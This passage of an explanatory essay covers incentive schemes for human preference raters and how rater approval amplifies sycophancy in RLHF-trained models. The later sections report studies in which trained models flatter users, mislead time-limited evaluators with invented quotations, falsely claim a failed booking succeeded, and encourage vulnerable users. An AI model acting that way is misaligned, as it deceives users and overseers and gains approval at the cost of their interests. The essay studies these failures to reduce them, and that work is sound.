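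The company could also write gold questions in which the correct answer is the less satisfying one. For the customer who wanted the source of a quotation, one answer could name a book that does not contain it, and the other could say that nobody has been able to verify the quotation. A rater who prefers the more satisfying answer would fail the check, even if her ratings were consistent.

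## Bonuses for agreeing with other raters

A company can use gold questions only if it knows the answers, and many comparisons have no correct answer. It can instead give the same comparison to two raters and pay each a bonus if their labels match. Any item can then serve as a check, so raters cannot limit their effort to the checks.

The simplest version, known as output agreement, pays raters whenever their choices match. Raters can earn the full bonus without reading anything, because two people agree every time if both always click the first answer or both always choose the longer one. In the example of noise and memory, two careful raters agree only 61 percent of the time, so they earn less for slower work. The careless raters don't need to coordinate, because length is an obvious rule for each of them to follow.

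Output agreement also discourages honest minority opinions. Suppose a rater reads both answers and prefers B, but correctly guesses that 73 percent of people prefer A. She has a 73 percent chance of a bonus if she reports A and a 27 percent chance if she tells the truth.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement would give her a reason to hide her complaint.

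Their solution, peer prediction, uses one rater's report to calculate the probability of each possible report from a second rater. The first rater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability calculated for the second rater's actual report.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product makes a good impression on 85 percent of raters, and a bad one on 45 percent. A rater with a bad impression should therefore expect the next rater to have a good one with probability 0.54. After a good impression, the figure is 0.71. The possible scores are:

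| First rater's report | Score if the second rater reports "good" | Score if the second rater reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Bad" | −0.62 | −0.77 |

Under output agreement, a rater with a bad impression would report "good", because she expects a 54 percent chance that the other rater will report "good". With these scores, she does better by telling the truth, averaging −0.69 instead of −0.75 for lying. The company can add a constant to the scores so that nobody has to pay to take part, and multiply them to increase the reward for honesty and effort.

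The incentive is weak, though. For a false report to cost her $1 on average, the company would have to pay roughly $15 per point. Her pay for a single false report would then vary by more than $13 depending on what another rater said.

The method also requires that the company know the probabilities in the example, and that raters believe the same probabilities and care only about their average pay. A company could estimate the probabilities from old labels, but the estimates would be wrong if careless raters produced those labels.

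One rater's opinion must also reveal something about another's. For example, one of the methods in *Theorist Toolbox*, a 2026 paper on using AI agents for economic theory, tried to design a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading. The score did not depend on what the grader had observed, so it could not reward honesty, and the method's internal reviewer rejected the scheme. The paper also points out that honesty is only one of several stable outcomes in peer prediction, and that uninformative reports can pay at least as well.

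In the eBay-style example, if everyone always reports "good", each rater scores −0.34 every time, compared with an average of about −0.63 if everyone is honest. Nobody gains by being the first to tell the truth, because a report of "bad" would score −0.62. Peer prediction rewards a rater for honesty when the others are honest, but it can also reward the whole group for not looking at the product.

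### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed another method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will choose each option. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

with a further reward for accurate predictions. If 40 percent of raters choose B but they predicted 30 percent on average, everyone who chose B scores ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29. Those who chose A score ln(0.60/0.70), or −0.15. The method therefore rewards answers that are surprisingly common, even if they are not the most common.

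Raters earn more by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers B usually predicts more support for B than someone who prefers A does. She therefore expects the average prediction to understate support for B, which makes B her best answer. Someone who prefers A expects the same about A.

The company does not need to know raters' beliefs in advance, but the theory assumes that all raters start with the same beliefs. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) also point out, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, that the method's guarantee holds only as the number of raters for each item grows without limit. A company that buys one or two labels per comparison has far too few raters. A later version works for small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that raters can earn its maximum reward by all giving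 the same answer.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said whether they recognized brand names and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying people by score made their answers more truthful. But people answering such a questionnaire already know whether a name looks familiar, while a rater comparing two answers to a legal question has to do some work before she has an honest opinion to report.

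Shaw, Horton and Chen's 2011 experiment, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared a range of financial and social incentives on a task closer to rating, in which untrained workers in an online labor market answered questions about the content of a website. Workers did better than chance overall, though results varied a lot with the difficulty of the question. The Bayesian truth serum and a financial penalty for disagreeing with other workers clearly improved accuracy, while most of the other incentives had weak effects. Workers in India did significantly worse than workers in the United States under every scheme.

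Both successful schemes offered money and gave workers a reason to think about how other people would answer. Perhaps this made workers look at the website again, in which case the exact payment formula may not matter much. The questions also had correct answers, which gave careful workers something to agree on. Thinking about other people's answers may be less helpful when the question is which of two replies is better, because a rater can predict a popular mistake as easily as a correct judgment.

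The peer truth serum is a simpler relative that pays for agreement without asking for predictions, and it pays more when the label is rare. If 80 percent of labels are A and 20 percent are B, a match on A earns 1/0.8, or 1.25 points, and a match on B earns 1/0.2, or 5 points. A rater who always reports the same label therefore averages one point, whichever label it is. An honest rater averages more, provided that others are more likely to hold an opinion when she holds it.

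*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested the peer truth serum because adding more workers does not correct a bias they all share. It reports that the scheme corrected such biases and raised accuracy by up to 80 percent. The typical improvement was smaller, but the result is encouraging evidence that paying more for unpopular answers can help.

### Subtracting agreement that needs no effort

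Dasgupta and Ghosh use the fact that raters judge many items. Two people who always click the first answer agree on the same comparison, but they also "agree" if the company matches one person's label for a question about noise with the other's label for a question about tax. That second kind of agreement cannot reflect any reading. Their score is therefore

agreement on shared items − agreement across unrelated items

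The company estimates the second part from the labels that each rater gave on other items.

| What both raters do | Agreement on shared items | Agreement across unrelated items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Flip coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always click the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, every item has a true answer that the company doesn't know. If the two labels are equally common, raters who agree 80 percent of the time would each be right about 89 percent of the time. A rater does best by working carefully and honestly when the others do too. When everyone works this way, they all earn more than in any other stable outcome, which peer prediction could not guarantee.

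Suppose, as before, that a careful comparison costs a rater $1 of extra time. If her partner is careful, her care adds 0.3 to her expected score, so it pays only if the bonus exceeds $3.33 per point. If her partner is careful on only half the items, her care adds 0.15, and the bonus must exceed $6.67 per point. If she expects everyone else to guess, no bonus will make her careful. A company that introduces the scheme among demoralized raters may therefore see no change.

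Dasgupta and Ghosh show that careful work becomes essentially the only stable outcome if there is any chance, however small, that each item has a trusted rater who judges it honestly and more accurately than random guessing. The company doesn't have to know who that rater is. But a small chance produces only a small incentive, so the company may have to pay far more per point.

Close comparisons also make the bonus expensive. If every comparison were like the one about noise and memory, careful raters would agree 61 percent of the time and score only 0.11. Being careful would then pay off only if the bonus were above about $9.50 per point. If careful raters split evenly, they score zero however hard they work.

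Mismatches also add to the cost. When the two labels are equally common, a match scores 0.5 and a mismatch scores −0.5. Raters would object to losing money over a disagreement, so the company would have to add at least half a point to every payment. At $3.33 per point, that adds $1.67 per comparison, even for raters who answer at random. This amount could replace part of the base pay, but it would not reward careful work.

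### Recent work on preference labels

Most of these guarantees concern the average score, but companies often pay a fixed bonus for passing a cutoff. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that the strategy with the best average score can be a worse way to pass a cutoff. One example uses a later scheme based on the same subtraction, in which two raters judge the same two comparisons. If honest raters agree 80 percent of the time and both labels are equally common, an honest rater gets the worst possible score about 2 percent of the time, while a rater who always reports the same label never gets it. A rater who would lose her job for the worst score is therefore safer giving the same label every time without reading the answers.

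Zhang and colleagues propose a rule called enforced agreement. The company decides in advance how many of a rater's labels should be A, say 50 out of 100. If she reports A 60 times, the company randomly changes ten of those labels to B before it counts her matches, so she gains nothing by reporting the popular label too often. With two possible labels, honesty gives her the best chance of reaching any number of matches the company requires for a bonus, as long as other people report honestly and tend to agree with her more often than chance would predict.

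The researchers cite preference labels for AI training as a motivation, but they tested the rule in simulations. They used two older collections of labels to estimate how people's judgments agree, one on whether chemical compounds were suitable to synthesize and the other on the mood of tweets. In the main test of cost, 50 simulated raters each judged 50 of 500 items. The company paid less for a given level of effort when it combined a fixed bonus for scores above a cutoff with enforced agreement than it did under any other scheme. This advantage grew as the company asked for more effort.

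These simulated raters responded to incentives exactly as the theory assumes. Real raters would have to understand the rule, or at least trust it, and some might object to a company changing their labels at random. No one seems to have published an experiment that pays people under any of these rules to compare language models' answers.

Raters may also misreport to influence the model rather than to save time. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Hao and Duan in which raters distort their reports to pull the combined result toward their own preferences, while the company gradually learns whose reports are most accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses training methods that remove the reward for such distortion but involve a trade-off with the final model's quality. An agreement bonus does little to stop raters who share a cause, because they will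 agree with one another.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the language models themselves. Several models answer a question, and an answer earns a high score if it helps a separate, possibly weaker model predict another model's answer. The rationale is that honest and informative answers better predict what others will say. This would reduce dependence on raters' approval, though models trained on similar data may also share mistakes.

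### Yes-men

Vendors often compare raters with a reviewer instead of with one another. The standard economic account of how this can go wrong is Prendergast (1993), *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains, a boss in the model wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can work to find a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

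An employee whose research points to 80, but who suspects that the boss believes 60, then has a reason to report something in between. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (De Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) describes this temptation to bias the report as the focus of Prendergast's analysis. The boss gets less new information, even if the employee has done the research. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay so that its workers report honestly.

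A rater who knows more than her reviewer is in the same position. Suppose she spends ten minutes comparing two legal answers and finds that the longer one cites a court case that does not exist. If the reviewer notices such errors 30 percent of the time and otherwise prefers the longer answer, her honest label will match the reviewer's 30 percent of the time, and the wrong label will match 70 percent of the time. The more she learns about the reviewer's habits, the more she can earn by ignoring what she found. A majority vote has the same effect if most of the voters would miss the error.

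*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a well-designed contract can, in theory, get both hard work and honest reports, so Prendergast's conclusion is not inevitable. In practice, a simple bonus for matching the reviewer is much easier to write than an optimal contract.

Overcoming Bias suggests that the boss should hide his opinion for as long as possible and, unless teamwork is valuable, keep employees from discussing their estimates. A vendor could do this by assigning reviewers at random and keeping them anonymous. But raters need feedback to improve, and they learn something about what reviewers like from every correction. The vendor could reduce this problem by having reviewers explain factual errors in detail and leaving close calls out of a rater's score.

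Instructions raise a similar difficulty. In de Bettignies and Zabojnik's model, a manager who shares what she knows can save the worker time, but may also weaken the worker's incentive to find out more. By analogy, explaining to raters how to check a citation should help them work, but showing them which answer an AI judge preferred might mostly give them an answer to agree with.

Competition between raters might not help. Cummins and Nyman (2013) show that employees who compete for rank can become yes-men too, and that individual contracts ease the problem. This is a reason to prefer a fixed pass mark to a bonus for the top raters on a project.

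### A shared taste for flattery

Subtracting agreement across unrelated items removes the reward for always clicking the first answer. It does not remove the reward for always choosing the answer that sides with the user. That answer may be A in one comparison and B in the next, so two raters with this habit agree on every shared item but only half the time across unrelated ones. They score

1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5

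while careful raters score 0.3. The same is true of raters who always choose the longer answer.

This is an inference from the formula, not a result that Dasgupta and Ghosh report. It is consistent with their proof, because raters in their model who make no effort can only guess at random. Real raters can see which answer is longer or more flattering, and can use that to coordinate without communicating.

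A rater may then earn less by being careful. Suppose the flattering answer is the better one half the time. Careful raters and raters who prefer flattery will agree with each other only by chance, so each group earns a bonus only when matched with someone from the same group. If a share s of raters prefers flattery, their average bonus is 0.5 × s, while careful raters average 0.3 × (1 − s). Raters who prefer flattery earn more once s exceeds 37.5 percent, or at a lower share if choosing the flattering answer also saves time.

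The company could match raters with trusted experts who don't share the habit. But if all the ordinary raters chose flattery, careful judgment would pay better only if experts made up more than 62.5 percent of the partners, whereas a tiny chance of a trusted partner is enough in Dasgupta and Ghosh's model. Enforced agreement would not help either, because raters who always choose flattery will still report A about half the time if the company puts the answers in random order.

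The Bayesian truth serum rewards a shared bias most when raters underestimate how common it is. If 80 percent of raters choose the flattering answer and everyone predicts 80 percent, neither answer earns a bonus for being surprisingly common. If everyone predicts only 65 percent, raters who chose the flattering answer score 0.21 and the others score −0.56.

Some raters may sincerely prefer an answer that agrees with the user. They are not cheating, and a scheme that rewards honest opinions should pay them. But the company wanted to know which answer would serve the user better, and these payment rules can at best reveal which one the rater prefers.

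If the company can identify the flattering answer in each pair, it can record each choice as "sides with the user" or "does not" instead of A or B. Someone who always chooses flattery then gives the same label every time, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction brings their score down to zero. Careful raters still score 0.3 if the flattering answer is better in half the comparisons. The company would have to know about any other habit it wanted to stop rewarding, such as choosing by length, and use a separate calculation for each.

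## How rater approval becomes sycophancy in trained models

Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever scores higher, so even if raters only slightly prefer answers that agree with them, training can make the model much more agreeable. The same preference would make a model that only copied its raters slightly too agreeable.

### From a small lean to a strong habit

Suppose a user writes that noise hurts memory, which is true of some kinds of noise. One reply opens by agreeing and the other by adding a qualification, but they are equally accurate. Raters choose the agreeing reply 55 percent of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices when it scores that reply higher by

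ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

Companies usually don't let training pursue reward without limit, because the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, and training maximizes

average reward − w × distance from the starting model

Here w is the weight of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. This problem has an exact solution: multiply each reply's starting probability by exp(reward / w), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two kinds of reply, this gives

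new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(gap / w)

If w is 0.1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time (odds of 1 to 1) ends up at odds of 7.4 to 1 and agrees about 88 percent of the time.

| Penalty weight (w) | Agreeing replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

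At a penalty weight of 1, the model agrees exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement. A weaker penalty amplifies their preference. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that started at 1 percent would rise to only 7 percent at a weight of 0.1.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a general version of this result. The derivation assumes unlimited preference labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. The two-reply formula also assumes that all agreeing replies earn the same score. If scores vary, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can dominate under a weak penalty, even when agreeing replies score lower on average. Because real training often stops short of the optimum, the 88 percent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

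By the same arithmetic, training can make a model more accurate. If the user is wrong and 60 percent of raters choose the correction, training at a weight of 0.1 cuts false agreement from half of the replies to less than 2 percent. Whether training makes a model sycophantic therefore depends on whether most raters prefer agreement or correction when the user is wrong.

### How far raters lean

A lean of 55 percent is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices, with the others held constant. A single feature changed the probability that raters would choose an answer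 by up to about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances.

Newer work from Meta suggests that much of this lean is harmless. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade how strongly answers validated what the user had said. When two answers differed in this respect, people chose the more validating one about 59 percent of the time, both in Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the figure was only about 52 percent.

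These percentages do not control for accuracy, and an answer should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore split the comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the share of all pairs, including ties, in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
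|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

On Chatbot Arena, people strongly favored agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships, while raters for Community Alignment slightly favored the less agreeable answer. The datasets differ in their raters, instructions and questions, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference. It does suggest that human raters' preference for false agreement is not fixed.

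Sharma and colleagues also tested what raters do when the user is wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and had crowd workers without internet access choose between a reply that explained the mistake and one that endorsed it. To make the endorsement convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The workers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher 45 percent of the time.

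The crowd workers had not written the prompts and had no stake in the users' beliefs. So their mistakes look more like a failure to recognize the truth than a wish to hear agreement, although some workers may have shared the users' misconceptions.

Shapira and colleagues measured the resulting reward gaps in publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

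The researchers then sampled several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others. This supports the predicted direction of the effect and also means that most of the rewards pushed toward correction.

### Evaluators with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what training does when people have little time to check a model's output. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. Afterward, 35 people recruited through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

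| Task and source of reward | Change in approval after training | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Their wrong answers became harder to catch because they contained more consistent arguments, along with invented quotations and statistics. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests the students wrote.

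Carelessness does not seem to explain the increase. Evaluators of the stories earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes before and after the model's training. The students could earn $9 for a confident correct judgment but $1 for a confident wrong one, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Every group was offered a bonus, so the experiment does not show how much the bonus helped. But people were still misled when a correct judgment paid twice as much as a wrong one.

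In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the original paper's training. The code cut stories to less than a tenth of their typical length, so the model lacked the information it needed for 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. On those questions, neither model had the information to identify the correct answer, so training could reward little besides sounding right.

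When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen's experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence of what can happen when the judge cannot check the answers, an extreme form of the credence problem.

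### Approval from users

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. A user reveals more, and the model can adapt to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

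In one setting, a booking tool failed but the user could not see this, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful temptations to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Only 2 percent of the users rewarded encouragement, but the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions. It encouraged them and gave the others sensible advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change.

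Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by having another model remove harmful replies from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about the booking but started talking users out of making one. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. They designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the study shows what training can do with such ratings but not how many real users would give them.

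OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

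The other changes involved the model's memory of users and fresher data. OpenAI published no figures isolating the effect of the clicks and did not say how much of the main reward came from paid raters. The episode is good evidence that user approval can be risky as a reward, but it provides little evidence about how paid raters compare.

User approval also helped the update pass review. In a small trial before launch, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over such problems even when users approve. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to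 long-term satisfaction.

Experiments confirm that people rate sycophantic advice more highly. In one study from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was set up either to side with them or not to. People whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt more certain that they had been right, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship.

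The sycophantic group rated quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. A rough calculation from the margin of error suggests that a randomly chosen person in that group would give a higher rating than one in the other group about 59 percent of the time. Under the same idealized assumptions, training on such ratings with a penalty weight of 0.1 would raise the share of sycophantic replies from 50 percent to about 97 percent.

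### Current rates and other causes

Sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages designed to get them to agree when they should not. The rate of sycophantic responses ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent, depending on the model. The test did not include the newest models of late 2026.

Rates of sycophancy also depend heavily on the topic and on how researchers count. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes an Anthropic analysis that found sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. These two topics were the exceptions among the areas of personal guidance Anthropic examined.

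Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told these people they were not at fault 51 percent of the time. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions far more often than people did. But that comparison excludes replies that took no clear side, which left only about 900 of roughly 3,000 replies for a typical model.

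Raters cannot fully explain these rates. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so it must have come partly from the model's initial training text or from the sample exchanges. Reinforcement learning then made some kinds worse, such as praising an argument because the user liked it. But other kinds became less common when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model.

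Instructions to AI judges can also produce sycophancy without any human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. For each value, the researchers trained one small model with these rules and another with rules that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time and the second 36.9 percent. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps.

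This is amplification, though much milder than in the worked example. The researchers had also picked the 20 values most likely to cause problems. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

Information about the user can have a larger effect than such rules. When the researchers placed a short profile of the user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. No rater was involved at that stage, although earlier training may have taught the models how to respond to such profiles.

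Reward models add errors of their own, much as the AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favored flattery when people did not. Even with perfectly accurate labels, a reward model might learn that agreement is good in general if users in the training data are usually right, because raters would correctly reward agreement in most comparisons. Paying raters more would not solve that problem, because their labels would already be correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the data so that it contains enough cases where the user needs correcting.

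### Which causes pay could change

Raters may choose a false but agreeable reply because they are careless, cannot see the mistake, or like agreement. The amplification formula roughly estimates how each cause affects the model. In the table, the user is wrong, the penalty weight is 0.1, and the model starts out agreeing half the time. Raters who notice the mistake always choose the correction.

| Raters | How often they choose the false reply | False replies after training |
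|---|---|---|
| Notice 20% of mistakes, otherwise agree 55% of the time | 44% | 8% |
| The same, but flip a coin on half the comparisons | 47% | 23% |
| Never notice mistakes, agree 55% of the time | 55% | 88% |
| Notice 20% of mistakes, otherwise agree 70% of the time | 56% | 92% |

The percentages are far too precise to use as predictions, but the differences between the rows are informative. The raters in the first row miss most mistakes, yet training on their labels still removes most of the false replies. With a lean of 55 percent, the correction wins most comparisons if raters notice just over about one mistake in 11.

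Raters who choose at random weaken that correction but don't reverse it. Careless raters do more damage if they save time by always choosing the reply that agrees with the user. If raters made half their choices this way, the false reply would win 72 percent of comparisons and the model would almost always agree with the user. Changing how raters are paid has the best chance of helping here, because a company can stop rewarding speed and use hidden checks to catch careless raters.

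Paying a rater more for the same three minutes is unlikely to help if the rater cannot spot the mistake. Wen's evaluators already had an incentive to be accurate and used all the time they were given. The extra money would have to pay for something that makes mistakes easier to spot, such as more time, access to sources or a rater who knows the subject.

Raters who like agreement may have already read both replies carefully, so paying them to take more care would not change their preference. Gold questions with unwelcome correct answers might change their labels on topics where the company knows the answer, but raters could still favor agreement on other topics. Bonuses for matching a reviewer or other raters could reinforce this preference if those people share it. Changing raters' pay would not affect the ordinary users whose clicks went into the GPT-4o update.

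### Changing who judges

Shapira and colleagues add a reason to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the replies. Raters may favor agreement because they share the user's mistaken belief, which is most likely when the rater is the user. The researchers predict that having different people write the prompts and judge the replies would reduce sycophancy, but they did not test this. The strong preference for false agreement on Chatbot Arena, where people judge replies to their own prompts, is consistent with the prediction.

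Having someone other than the user rate the replies would also make it harder for the model to adapt to the person judging it, as Williams and colleagues point out. But some raters may prefer a supportive reply even when they do not share the user's belief. Others will not know the truth, like the crowd workers who endorsed the harder misconceptions. A company could test the idea cheaply by making half of the users' claims false and having both the people who wrote the prompts and strangers compare the same replies.

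### Helping raters check

Sharma and colleagues deliberately kept their raters off the internet, and Wen and colleagues limited their raters' time, so neither experiment shows how well people would do with better tools. Wen and colleagues list several forms of help, such as criticism written by another AI model and debates between models, but note that researchers have seldom tested them on subtle, misleading errors. The 266 misconceptions would suit such a test. One group of raters could search the web, another could read an AI model's criticism of both replies, and a third could work unaided.

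When software can check the answer, the company does not need rater approval to measure accuracy. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of models trained on imperfect rewards.

### Asking later

A rater could also wait to see what happens when someone follows the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them before buying one or none. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one would have done.

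Another language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. When it chose immediately after the conversations, satisfaction rose during training but the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before choosing, satisfaction and value both rose. With this training, the assistant told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K.

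Information about the outcome has to come from a source other than the assistant, or the assistant could mislead the rater about the outcome too. Liang and colleagues' simulation used the real product features for this. They report that their method also improved purchases and satisfaction in a study with human participants. The assistants it trained were more truthful on general tests, even though they were trained only on shopping.

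Delayed ratings make a rater more like an asker who has used the answer, so they suit code, recipes and purchases. They work less well for credence goods such as personal advice, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. Someone who follows bad advice not to apologize after a quarrel may never learn what an apology would have achieved, and may stay satisfied with the advice for years. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight would miss such cases.

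### Scoring accuracy apart from approval

Asking people what they learned from a conversation, rather than only whether they liked it, can lead a company to reward a chatbot for challenging them instead of agreeing with them. Prism Agenda, a Korean blog, describes a 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Some talked to a chatbot that agreed with them, some to one that challenged them, and the rest to a popular chatbot without special instructions. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, but those with the challenging one felt they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot affected people much as the agreeing one did.

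Because of the halo effect, separate questions will not help much if the same rater answers both without checking anything. It seems safer to have experts or software judge accuracy and have users judge how much they liked the reply. The company could then use the users' scores only to choose between replies that had passed the accuracy check. The 55 percent lean would still affect those choices, but the model could not get a higher score by agreeing with a false claim that the experts or software had caught.

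Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the ordinary reward and subtracting a penalty for agreement when the user is wrong. They prove that the smallest effective penalty is

penalty = w × ln(M₁ / M₀)

where M₁ is the average of exp(reward / w) over the starting model's agreeing replies and M₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. If M₁ is smaller than M₀, no penalty is needed. In the worked example the penalty is 0.20, exactly the gap that the raters' lean created, and the model would go back to agreeing half the time. It would be no more sycophantic than before training, but no less so either.

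The company can apply the penalty only if it can recognize agreement and knows when the user is wrong. If it penalized all agreement, the model would learn to contradict people who were right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the highest-scoring replies less sycophantic.

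In a simpler approach, Sharma and colleagues added an exchange to each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. In the exchange, the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The reward model then favored replies that were less sycophantic, without any new labels from raters, but it still fell well short of a perfect judge. Given 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic, a perfect judge would have found a truthful one for about 75 percent of the hardest misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model without the added exchange did so for only about 25 percent.
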